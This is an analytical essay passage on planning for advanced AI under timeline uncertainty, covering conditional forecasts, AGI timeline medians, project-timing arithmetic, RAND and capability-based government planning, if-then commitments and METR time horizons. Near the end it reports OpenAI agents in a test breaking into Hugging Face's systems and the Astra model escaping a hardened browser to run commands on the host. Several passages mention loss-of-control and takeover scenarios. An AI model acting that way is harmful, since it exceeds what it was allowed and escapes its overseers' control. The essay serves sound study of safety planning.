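Conditional questions can also help identify which future events are worth watching. In its "Conditional Trees" study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to draw simplified networks of events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones before it. The aim was to produce good forecasting questions about a complicated subject, the risks of advanced AI. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

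A question is informative if its answer would, on average, change the forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance. One warning sign has a 50% chance of appearing, and the forecaster would raise the estimate to 15% if it appeared and lower it to 5% if it didn't. The estimate moves by 5 percentage points either way. A second sign has only a 1% chance of appearing, and the forecaster would raise the estimate to 60% if it appeared and lower it to about 9.5% if it didn't. The average movement is only about 1 percentage point, so the second sign is less informative than the first, though a planner would still want to know if it appeared.

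This calculation uses only the forecaster's own beliefs, so it can't show that those beliefs are right. Testing the 15% and the 5% requires waiting to see whether the disaster happens, and only one of the two numbers will ever apply. The Metaculus series based on the study has ten questions and runs until July 2100. The study therefore mainly tests a way to choose questions, and so far provides little evidence about the accuracy of conditional forecasts.

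The Forecasting Research Institute has also used conditional questions to investigate a disagreement among 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts about how much danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* describes the method as asking both sides many questions of the form "how likely is this outcome if that event happens?" and then comparing which events matter most to each side. An event helps to locate the disagreement if the two sides expect it to move their estimates in opposite directions, or if it matters to only one side.

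One limitation, according to the same essay, is that people who disagree often divide up the world in different ways, so a list of conditions that makes sense to one may mean little to the other. One analyst may think that the length of a war depends on negotiations, and another that it depends on shell production. If the first analyst writes all the questions, the second will answer that none of the events matters much, and no question will cover shell production. Letting each side write some of the questions should help.

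### Whether scenarios change investment choices

Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops in which transport experts judged real investments, such as roads, railways and ports, for a 30-year planning period. The experts included company executives and government planners, and the agencies that hosted the workshops intended to use their advice. Each expert gave recommendations before seeing any scenario. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, keeping the mix of organisations similar across groups. The experts judged the investments again after studying their own scenario, and once more after the groups had compared results.

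Experts changed their recommendation or their confidence after seeing all the scenarios in 189 of 343 judgements at a state transport department and 198 of 285 at an ocean port. But the changes in confidence largely cancelled out. Average confidence at the port was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after, which does not support the findings of either earlier experiment.

Working with a single scenario shifted experts' opinions towards what suited that scenario. At the port, when experts changed their minds about an investment that their group considered useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes favoured the investment, compared with 47% of all changes. For investments that the group considered wasteful, 69% of the changes were against, compared with 53% overall. The experts' own votes decided which investments counted as useful or wasteful, so some of this agreement is built into the method.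 The result still gives some reason to worry when planners develop one "main scenario" in detail and only sketch the others.

The third workshop, at a federal transport agency, comes closest to testing a conditional plan. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, from committing to specific projects at one end to setting aside money for later decisions at the other.

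| Strategy | Before the scenarios | After the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Second most flexible strategy | 12% | 23% |
| Set money aside (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

The workshop made experts more willing to choose flexible strategies, although half of their choices were still for the least flexible one. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that American infrastructure was in such poor condition that many experts may have wanted to start building regardless of what the future held.

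The 351 pairs of answers are weaker evidence than their number might suggest, because they came from only 27 people, each answering 13 related questions, and the statistical test treated them as independent. The study also had no control group, because the agencies needed every expert's advice. The questionnaire described how flexible each strategy was, so after a day of discussing uncertainty, some experts may have picked the answer that seemed expected of them.

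A preference for flexibility isn't necessarily an improvement. In the war ministry example, reserving supplies saved a third of the cost of error when they could arrive at once and nothing when they took 24 months. An expert who left a workshop wanting options in both cases would be right only in the first. Earlier studies don't settle the matter. Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenarios made students less sensitive to how a choice was worded, and that the students rated their own decisions as better. Another study found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but successful firms may have more time and money for it.

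Researchers could test decisions directly by giving some planners a single forecast and others a set of scenarios, having them all place orders for the same simulated war, and comparing the costs. A simulation would leave out much of what makes real planning hard, but it would give results within a day. The transport agencies plan over 30 years, so nobody will know until the 2040s whether the more flexible choices were worthwhile.

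## Preparing for advanced AI without knowing when it will arrive

Governments preparing for advanced AI can't wait until the 2040s to find out which plans worked, because many forecasters expect the technology before then. Forecasters also disagree about what would count as its arrival. Two forecasts ten years apart may be compatible if one is for AI that replaces programmers and the other is for AI that transforms the economy.

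### What the current forecasts are for

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. According to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in its August update.

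Kokotajlo has a separate forecast for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly all mental work. In the spring, his median date was 2030. By August, it was less than two and a half years away, according to a reader's comment on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI. By this he means AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were wrong.

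*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Sarma and colleagues report the results of a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts, a research group, asked thousands of AI researchers about two milestones. Metaculus also has two questions, and the second has stricter criteria.

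| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | By early 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
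| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Most of these forecasts have moved earlier over the past few years. The two medians in the AI Impacts survey moved 13 and 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Ord reproduces a chart in which the average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five within a five-year period. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says the evidence from the first half of 2026 shortened his timelines by about a year, and he thinks this is typical of people who follow the subject closely.

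Several of the medians are conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median of 2050 assumes that it does. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%, though multiplying a group's medians is only approximate. The AI Futures Project decided in August that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A law or a voluntary pause could delay the technology for years without making such a forecast wrong, so a planner who expects either one has to add the delay to the forecast.

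Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. The same researchers' median forecast for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than their median for machines that can do every task. Part of that gap is reasonable, because employers need time to adopt a technology, but Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question about the same milestone can also shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

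### Why no method has proved itself

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI's arrival. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier failed predictions. A forecaster can be well calibrated on whether an AI will pass a particular test next year and still be badly wrong about a vague event twenty years away.

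Forecasts about AI have a mixed record even on shorter-term questions. According to one analysis described by Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, Metaculus's forecasts only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress. A second analysis, of other AI questions, was more favourable but also found that AI questions tend to be harder than most. It is also unclear whose judgement to trust. In a tournament on existential risks, AI experts and forecasters with strong records debated for months, but their estimates of the risk from AI did not converge.

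The AI Futures Project has three ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive. It extrapolates from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, from the revenue of AI companies, and from "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes their software engineers. A simplified version of the uplift method starts from Kokotajlo's estimates that AI now makes engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that engineers will be 20 times as fast when the automated coder arrives. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

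The forecast date depends heavily on how much AI helps today, which nobody knows precisely. Kokotajlo treats a speed of 1.04 times normal as roughly the lowest plausible figure. Starting there, the gain over normal speed must double almost nine times, which moves the date to spring 2030. Raising the final speed from 20 to 32 times normal adds less than four months. Better measurement of current AI would therefore improve this forecast more than further debate about what an automated coder must be able to do.

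All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs to each method, and the group concedes that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. The methods also assume that recent trends will continue in some form, so a shortage of chips or electricity could make them all wrong.

*AI 2027* comes closest to having a track record, because it described events month by month. The group now estimates that AI has progressed 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Kokotajlo extrapolates from this pace, and at 75% of the scenario's speed the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The pace so far is useful evidence about the near term, but a forecaster who was right about two years of steady progress can still be wrong about what comes next. The section on mid-2026 also described China's government consolidating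 the country's AI projects, which the group says does not seem to have happened.

Many people remember *AI 2027* as a prediction that everything would happen in 2027. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He also said that a detailed story is less likely to be true than a vague one, but that working through the details is still valuable. Ord expects some people to treat the whole subject as discredited if 2027 passes uneventfully, partly because media reports presented the scenario as a precise prediction.

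### Ord's case for a wide distribution

Ord thinks the argument between "short" and "long" timelines is the wrong one for most people to have. He gives two reasons for spreading probability over many years. Well-informed people disagree, often because they come from different fields and know different things, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of the others are mistaken. The people on each side also have wide distributions. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

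Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, yet in the spring his 80% interval for AI as good as top experts ran from 2027 to after 2050. He considered 2028 the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord split this forecast into US presidential terms. The last column of the table shows the hazard, which is the chance that such AI arrives during a term if it has not arrived before the term begins.

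| Presidential term | Chance of arrival | Chance of no arrival before the term | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 100% | 28% |
| 2029–33 | 35% | 72% | 49% |
| 2033–37 | 13% | 37% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | 24% | – |

The current term had less than three years left when Ord wrote, so its hazard isn't directly comparable with the other two. After 2033 the hazard falls. If no such AI has arrived by January 2033, the forecast implies a 65% chance that it will take at least another four years. One reason for a slowdown, according to Wiblin, is that by about 2030 AI companies will be using so much of the world's chip production that they can no longer grow quickly by diverting chips from phones and games.

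The table is already out of date for Kokotajlo. In August his median was less than two and a half years away, which puts nearly half his probability in the current term. Ord also calls the milestone "transformative AI" when he divides up the forecast, but Kokotajlo was forecasting AI as good as top experts, which might take some time to have transformative effects.

Ord argues that a minister who hears experts disagree about when advanced AI will arrive shouldn't pick the convenient date or wait for more evidence. He compares picking the convenient date to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Waiting fails because the uncertainty will probably last until the technology is almost here, when most preparation would have to be rushed.

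Ord adds that a later arrival would change what people need to prepare, as well as how long they have. If transformative AI comes in 2028, the leading companies, the main technology and the US president will probably be the same as in 2026. By 2035, a financial bust may have removed today's leaders, and US limits on chip exports may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Preparations designed around the companies of 2026 could be useless by then, however early they were finished. This is a reason to write separate requirements for early and late arrival, rather than one plan with a movable deadline.

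### Objections to Ord

Some of Ord's critics accept the wide distribution of arrival dates but still think most people should prepare for early arrival. They expect the danger to be greater if AI comes soon, so effort would make more difference. A world that looks like the present one is also easier to plan for. They add that work done for an early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, whereas a ten-year research programme would not help if AI arrived in 2029.

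The last argument is probably sound for safety techniques and emergency plans. It is weaker for rules written around particular companies or chips, for the reasons Ord gives about 2035. Urgency can also do harm, because a company that believes AGI is close can use that belief to justify building it first, and so make the danger arrive sooner.

Ord and his critics also disagree about what people are doing now. Ord thinks governments and academics prepare too little for early arrival, but that specialists in AI safety already concentrate on it and may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. One objection is that in much of their research on problems other than controlling AI, the specialists assume without saying so that they will have time to finish. Ord says he isn't sure, because nobody has a full list of the work under way.

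Other critics doubt that anyone can forecast transformative AI, because nobody can say when it has arrived. Ord gives three examples of possible thresholds: AI that could take over if misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. These could be reached years apart, and nobody knows in what order. People may also argue for years about whether AI could take over, since only an actual takeover would settle the question.

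Ord answers that a precise milestone can be the wrong one. Forecasters could ask when AI will be able to do 99% of today's remote jobs, but the date would depend on the last few jobs, some of which may stay with humans for legal reasons. A planner would still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe.

Sarma and colleagues discuss a deeper objection to forecasting a single milestone. AI may be excellent at programming and poor at simple physical reasoning, so a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be either close to AGI or far from it. It seems best for planners to forecast the specific developments that would change what each plan requires. An unemployment fund needs a forecast of job losses, and a hospital network needs a forecast of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which may arrive years apart from the job losses.

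### How long a project can take

If a project helps only when it takes effect before transformative AI arrives, its expected value is its full value multiplied by the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by then. Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book's expected value is about 80% of its full value.

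Suppose one project takes effect immediately and is worth 1, while another takes five years and would be worth 1.5 if it were finished in time. Ord's distribution gives the slow project an 80% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 1.5 × 0.80 = 1.2, and it is the better choice. Kokotajlo's spring forecast has a median four years away, which puts that chance below 50%. The slow project's expected value is then less than 0.75, and the immediate project is better.

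In general, a slow project has to be worth at least 1 divided by the survival probability to match an immediate project worth 1.

| Forecast | Time until the project pays off | Survival probability | Value needed to match an immediate project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 3 years | 90% | 1.1 |
| Ord | 5 years | 80% | 1.25 |
| Ord | 12 years | 50% | 2.0 |
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | Just under 3 years | 72% | 1.4 |
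| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | 4 years | 50% | 2.0 |
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | Just under 7 years | 37% | 2.7 |

Someone who can't choose between the two forecasts can weight them. If we put Kokotajlo's five-year survival probability at 50%, which is slightly generous, the slow project is better for anyone who gives Ord's forecast a weight of more than about 56%. The disagreement therefore matters for this project, though it wouldn't for a five-year project worth three times an immediate one if Kokotajlo's five-year survival probability is at least a third. Ord says that a person's best option is often several times better than the next. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should keep to it in about half of cases.

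The calculation so far treats effort as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Suppose effort matters *k* times as much if AI arrives within five years, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. The slow project's value doesn't change, because it wouldn't be finished in time. On Ord's distribution, the immediate project is worth 0.2*k* + 0.8, which equals the slow project's 1.2 when *k* is 2. So if early arrival more than doubles the value of effort, even someone with Ord's timelines should choose the immediate project. On the spring Kokotajlo forecast, the slow project would win only if effort mattered less than half as much in the early case. That could be true if AI arrived so soon that nobody could do anything useful about it.

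These calculations assume that work left unfinished when advanced AI arrives is worthless. But a half-finished research programme may be worth something, and a trained researcher can switch to urgent work. A slow project that can deliver early results should therefore score higher than it would if only its completion date counted. A community of researchers can also divide its effort between projects, and it should usually support both kinds of work if each has diminishing returns.

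### Spending effort now or later

Three earlier works address how to spread effort over time, and their answers differ mainly because their assumptions differ. In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), Ord considered when an hour of work would do most good. People working shortly before the danger arrives will know more about it, which favours waiting. But some work is more valuable when done early, such as choosing the right direction for a field, improving one's own skills or recruiting others. He therefore favoured doing this groundwork first and more of the direct work later. The argument is qualitative, and it is strongest if there will be some warning before the danger arrives.

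Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015) accounts for uncertainty about the date. It assumes that extra work has diminishing returns and that more people will work on the problem in future. Those future workers can help prepare for a late arrival, but only today's workers can prepare for an early one. Cotton-Barratt concluded that people may be investing too little in preparing for an early arrival, even if it is unlikely.

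An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, that work on early arrival is useless for late arrival and vice versa, and that each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. The best plan then devotes 20% of all present and future work to early arrival. If the later workforce is the same size as today's, that equals 40% of today's effort. If it is four times as large, it equals all of today's effort, even though early arrival is only 20% likely. The result weakens as more of the work becomes useful in both cases, and those who favour short timelines say their own projects are useful in both.

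*The Optimal Timing of Spending on AGI Safety Work* (2022), by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, models how quickly funders should spend their money. The modelled funder can invest its capital or spend it, with diminishing returns, on research and influence, and wants to have a lot of both when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on reducing the risk from AI, and up to 35% on some assumptions about timelines and other inputs.

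A funder deciding when to spend mainly has to weigh investment returns against the chance of being too late. If Ord's 20% chance over five years is spread evenly, the hazard (the chance that advanced AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already) is about 4.4% a year. Money invested for a year at 5% is then worth 1.05 × 0.956 = 1.004 times as much as money spent today, so the two options are nearly equal. A median arrival date four years away implies a hazard of about 16% a year, and waiting a year then loses 12% of the money's expected value. Funders have another reason to spend early if they expect research to become more expensive as more donors arrive.

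### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat AGI forecasts as they treat other national security scenarios. Defence planners choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and demanding, and work out a response to each. They prepare for a war over Taiwan, for example, without waiting for agreement on its probability. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for AI in the same way, including for short timelines, and to use forecasts to build the scenarios instead of optimising for one date.

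GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus wrote most of the report's first draft, and the RAND researchers directed, checked and revised their work. The companies that make these models have an interest in how governments prepare for AI. The researchers disclose this, and the advice is close to ordinary planning under uncertainty, so readers can judge most of it on its merits. The models' role is a reason to check the report's summaries of other research against the originals.

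The report sorts policies by the evidence governments should wait for before acting. Security measures should respond to capabilities AI has been shown to have, even before anyone sells products with them. Support for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for displaced workers can respond to actual job losses, but governments have to build the systems for paying and retraining people years beforehand.

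For security, the report advises assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared would be much more harmful than preparing too soon. It doesn't say how much more, but the newsvendor rule can turn an assumed ratio into a deadline. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, preparations should finish by the date at which the chance of arrival reaches 10%. That is about 2029 on Ord's distribution and 2027 on Kokotajlo's spring forecast. These deadlines are only about two years apart, although the medians of the two forecasts were eight years apart. The disagreement between these forecasts therefore matters less the more harmful a late response would be.

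Sarma and colleagues also present the case against preparing too heavily. Badly designed rules could favour large companies over small ones, restrict useful defences and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. A planner can defend almost any amount of spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The report proposes looking for measures that do reasonably well in many futures, but this doesn't settle how much to spend. A ministry that has written a short-timeline scenario still has to judge how likely it is before dividing a fixed budget, as Ukraine's finance ministry found with its scenario of a longer war.

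The report also suggests that forecasts would be more useful if they showed how a decision would change the date AGI arrives. In a conditional forecast, forecasters might estimate when AGI will arrive if governments limit the computing power available for training, and when it will arrive if they don't. This may be hard to estimate because forecasts can affect the outcome. A confident forecast of early AGI attracts investment, which may make AGI arrive sooner.

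### Rating what governments can do

Mengesha and colleagues piloted capability-based planning, a more detailed form of planning that requires no arrival date. Their pilot covers 28 AI crisis scenarios in four groups: loss of control over an AI, a small group using AI to seize power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar scenarios, the team picked three yes-or-no features for each group, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios with different combinations.

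They then listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each scenario, a rater asks whether the capability would apply, whether a government could use it without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. The rater also scores how well it would work and how much it would harm others.

A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability gets credit for every scenario in which it helps at least moderately without serious side effects. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules, but not under one that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis outright, which these two seldom could. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios (about one of the 28), while containing deployed AI qualified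 in 32% (about nine).

Some of the loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated, with no substitute for any of those 12. If that is right, a government that builds half of the capabilities may get much less than half of the protection. The team also judged that governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance.

These results are very tentative. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and none got more than two ratings. The raters were members of the research team, not a panel of experts, and they had to guess how well governments would do things that no government has tried. They assumed a generally competent government instead of checking what any real one could do. Mengesha and colleagues say they don't hold the rankings strongly and that the pilot mainly shows how the method would work.

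The method also relies on forecasting more than it seems to. Weighting the scenarios equally favours whichever kind is most common, as it did on FEMA's list. The team admits that its collection fits a future of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress. The ratings don't cover costs or when to start building anything. A government would still need a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive to decide whether to begin with a capability that takes two years to build or one that takes ten.

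### Whether any action suits every timeline

Like the capability pilot, Sarma and colleagues recommend actions that should be useful whenever advanced AI arrives. Such actions have to be ready in time if it arrives early and still work if it arrives much later. Few of the usual proposals clearly meet both requirements.

| Action | AI arrives in two years | AI arrives in twenty years |
|---|---|---|
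| Name a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis | Ready in time | Useful if someone keeps the assignments up to date |
| Build government expertise in testing AI | Partly ready | Useful, but the tests need constant replacement |
| Create new ways of paying and retraining displaced workers | Probably too late | Useful |
| Found a new research field | Too late | Possibly very valuable |
| Write rules around today's leading AI companies | Useful if passed quickly | May no longer fit the industry |

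Naming a lead agency comes closest to a step that makes sense whenever advanced AI arrives, because it is quick and costs little. Mengesha and colleagues also suggest checking in advance which companies, allies and regulators would take part in a response. They cite a Chatham House study which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, when they already needed them.

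The most common recommendation is to build expertise in testing AI systems, but this expertise goes out of date faster than it might seem. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. A government that builds a testing unit in 2027 and then neglects it will have little useful expertise left by 2040, so the unit needs funding every year.

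Suppose a crisis unit costs 10 million dollars to set up and 2 million a year to run, and would prevent 40 million dollars of damage when advanced AI arrives. It is worth the money if AI arrives within 15 years, but not if it arrives later. Ord's distribution has a median 12 years away, which leaves a large chance that AI will take longer than 15. The unit may still be a good investment, especially if it helps with other emergencies. The government could limit the loss by reviewing the unit every five years, but the plan would then be conditional, and the government would need to decide what evidence would justify closing the unit.

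Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if AGI arrives as early as some company leaders expect. They conclude that governments should start at once and put the quick measures first. That is sensible, but it means the order of work depends on how soon AGI is expected, even if every measure is worth doing eventually. An official who can fund only one new programme this year must choose between a crisis exercise that could happen in March and a training scheme whose first graduates will arrive in 2031, and calling both no-regret actions doesn't help with that choice.

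## Safeguards triggered by AI capabilities instead of dates

An official who can't predict when advanced AI will arrive can tie safeguards to what AI systems can do. In an *if-then commitment*, an AI developer or regulator names a dangerous capability, chooses tests for it, and promises that certain protections will be in place if a model has it. The commitments Karnofsky (2024) describes also include a promise to delay the model if the protections aren't ready.

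Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and works through an example in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The dangerous capability is advising someone who wants to build a chemical or biological weapon and has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist knowledge. The model crosses the threshold if its advice gives that person, for instance, more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer may then offer the model only in a form that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also guard the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief could undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep a copy.

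Nobody can directly test how well a model would help someone make weapons, since the experiment would produce weapons. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that answers them badly would probably be little help, but good answers don't show that a model would be useful.

People can sign the same commitment without agreeing on when the threshold will be reached. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect to put the protections in place soon, while someone who thinks it will never come will expect to do little more than run the tests.

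Somebody still has to estimate how long the protections will take to build. Mengesha and colleagues write that if-then commitments "partially escape" the reliance on prediction, and this lead time is one reason they don't escape it fully. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky suggests that a developer could estimate how many years away the capability is and staff its security teams to be ready by then, which brings a date back into the plan. He also quotes Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, saying that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of finishing in time.

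### How early the warning has to come

The usual measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

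Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, and a developer starts building a safeguard when a model reaches 10 hours. The time horizon has to double twice to get from 10 hours to 40. If it doubles every seven months, the developer has 14 months to build the safeguard, and if it doubles every four months, the developer has 8. A safeguard that takes 12 months to build would be ready two months early in the first case and four months late in the second.

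With this margin, the safeguard will be ready in time only if the doubling time is at least six months. Current estimates fall on both sides of six months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for software tasks, depending on the starting year. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives two for cyberattack tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, along with its own calculation from METR's data. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports two more for cyberattacks, from the firm Lyptus Research.

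| Estimate | Doubling time | Warning from two doublings | 12-month safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software, since 2019 | 196 days | 12.9 months | 0.9 months to spare |
| METR, software, since 2023 | 131 days | 8.6 months | 3.4 months late |
| METR, software, since 2024 | 89 days | 5.8 months | 6.2 months late |
| AISI, from METR's data since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 8.4 months | 3.6 months late |
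| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 16 months | 4 months to spare |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 2.6 months late |
| Lyptus, cyber, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 19.6 months | 7.6 months to spare |
| Lyptus, cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 11.4 months | 0.6 months late |

AISI nearly halved its estimate in three months, so a developer that had set its warning margin in November 2025 would have needed to redo it by February. Two models that AISI tested afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, improved faster than either trend predicted, and AISI says it can't tell whether they mark a new trend or a single jump. Rounding can also affect the margin. METR rounds 196 days to seven months, but using the closer figure of six and a half cuts the time to spare from two months to less than one.

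The developer can allow for faster progress by setting the warning level lower. The number of doublings to allow for is the lead time divided by the doubling time. A 12-month safeguard and a four-month doubling time give three doublings, so the warning level is 5 hours instead of 10. A doubling time of 89 days gives about four, which lowers the level to 2.3 hours. METR puts Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, at 5.3 hours, which is above both levels. When the lead time is long and progress is fast, a developer that planned to start at the warning has to start now, so it has a firm commitment again.

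Capabilities also rise in steps, as new models arrive. Suppose one model measures 9.5 hours, just under the warning level, and the next, four months later, measures 19. The developer then gets the warning with about one doubling left, which gives it a little over four months instead of eight. Testing uses up some of that time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation usually takes at least a week or two, and METR skips some models altogether. Outsiders who test only released models learn even later. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released.

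The promise to delay is supposed to cover any time left before the safeguard is ready. With a four-month doubling time, the developer in the example would hold its models below 40 hours for four months while it finished the safeguard. A wrong forecast of the doubling time would then delay the developer's models without exposing anyone to an unprotected one. If the developer won't stop, it needs the forecast to be right to have the safeguard ready in time.

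### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI has had a capability framework since December 2023. Under the current version, a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI began preparing before any model had reached even the level below, called High. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the company said it was planning as though each new model could be High. This is *precautionary classification*, which means applying the safeguards when a model might have the capability, without waiting for proof. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

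On 7 August, six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. The phrase "cannot rule out" put the burden of proof on anyone who thought the model was safe, the reverse of Britain's ten-year rule.

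OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting for safer computing environments. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

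At that cost, monitoring that has a 10% chance of preventing harm is worthwhile if the harm would be more than roughly twice the cost of running the model. A model that might break into critical systems could easily do that much harm.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer.

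OpenAI still judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It restarted the large training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra in September, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The general version came with extra checks. OpenAI warned that these might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

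The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, although it wasn't the only cause. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI dates the two-week training pause from that incident. The restrictions on Astra are better evidence than the pause that the threshold worked.

OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February and had started securing its research systems after the July attack. Without that earlier work, the delay between the first announcement and the second would presumably have been longer than 25 days, so 25 days is not the full time that safeguards for a Critical model take.

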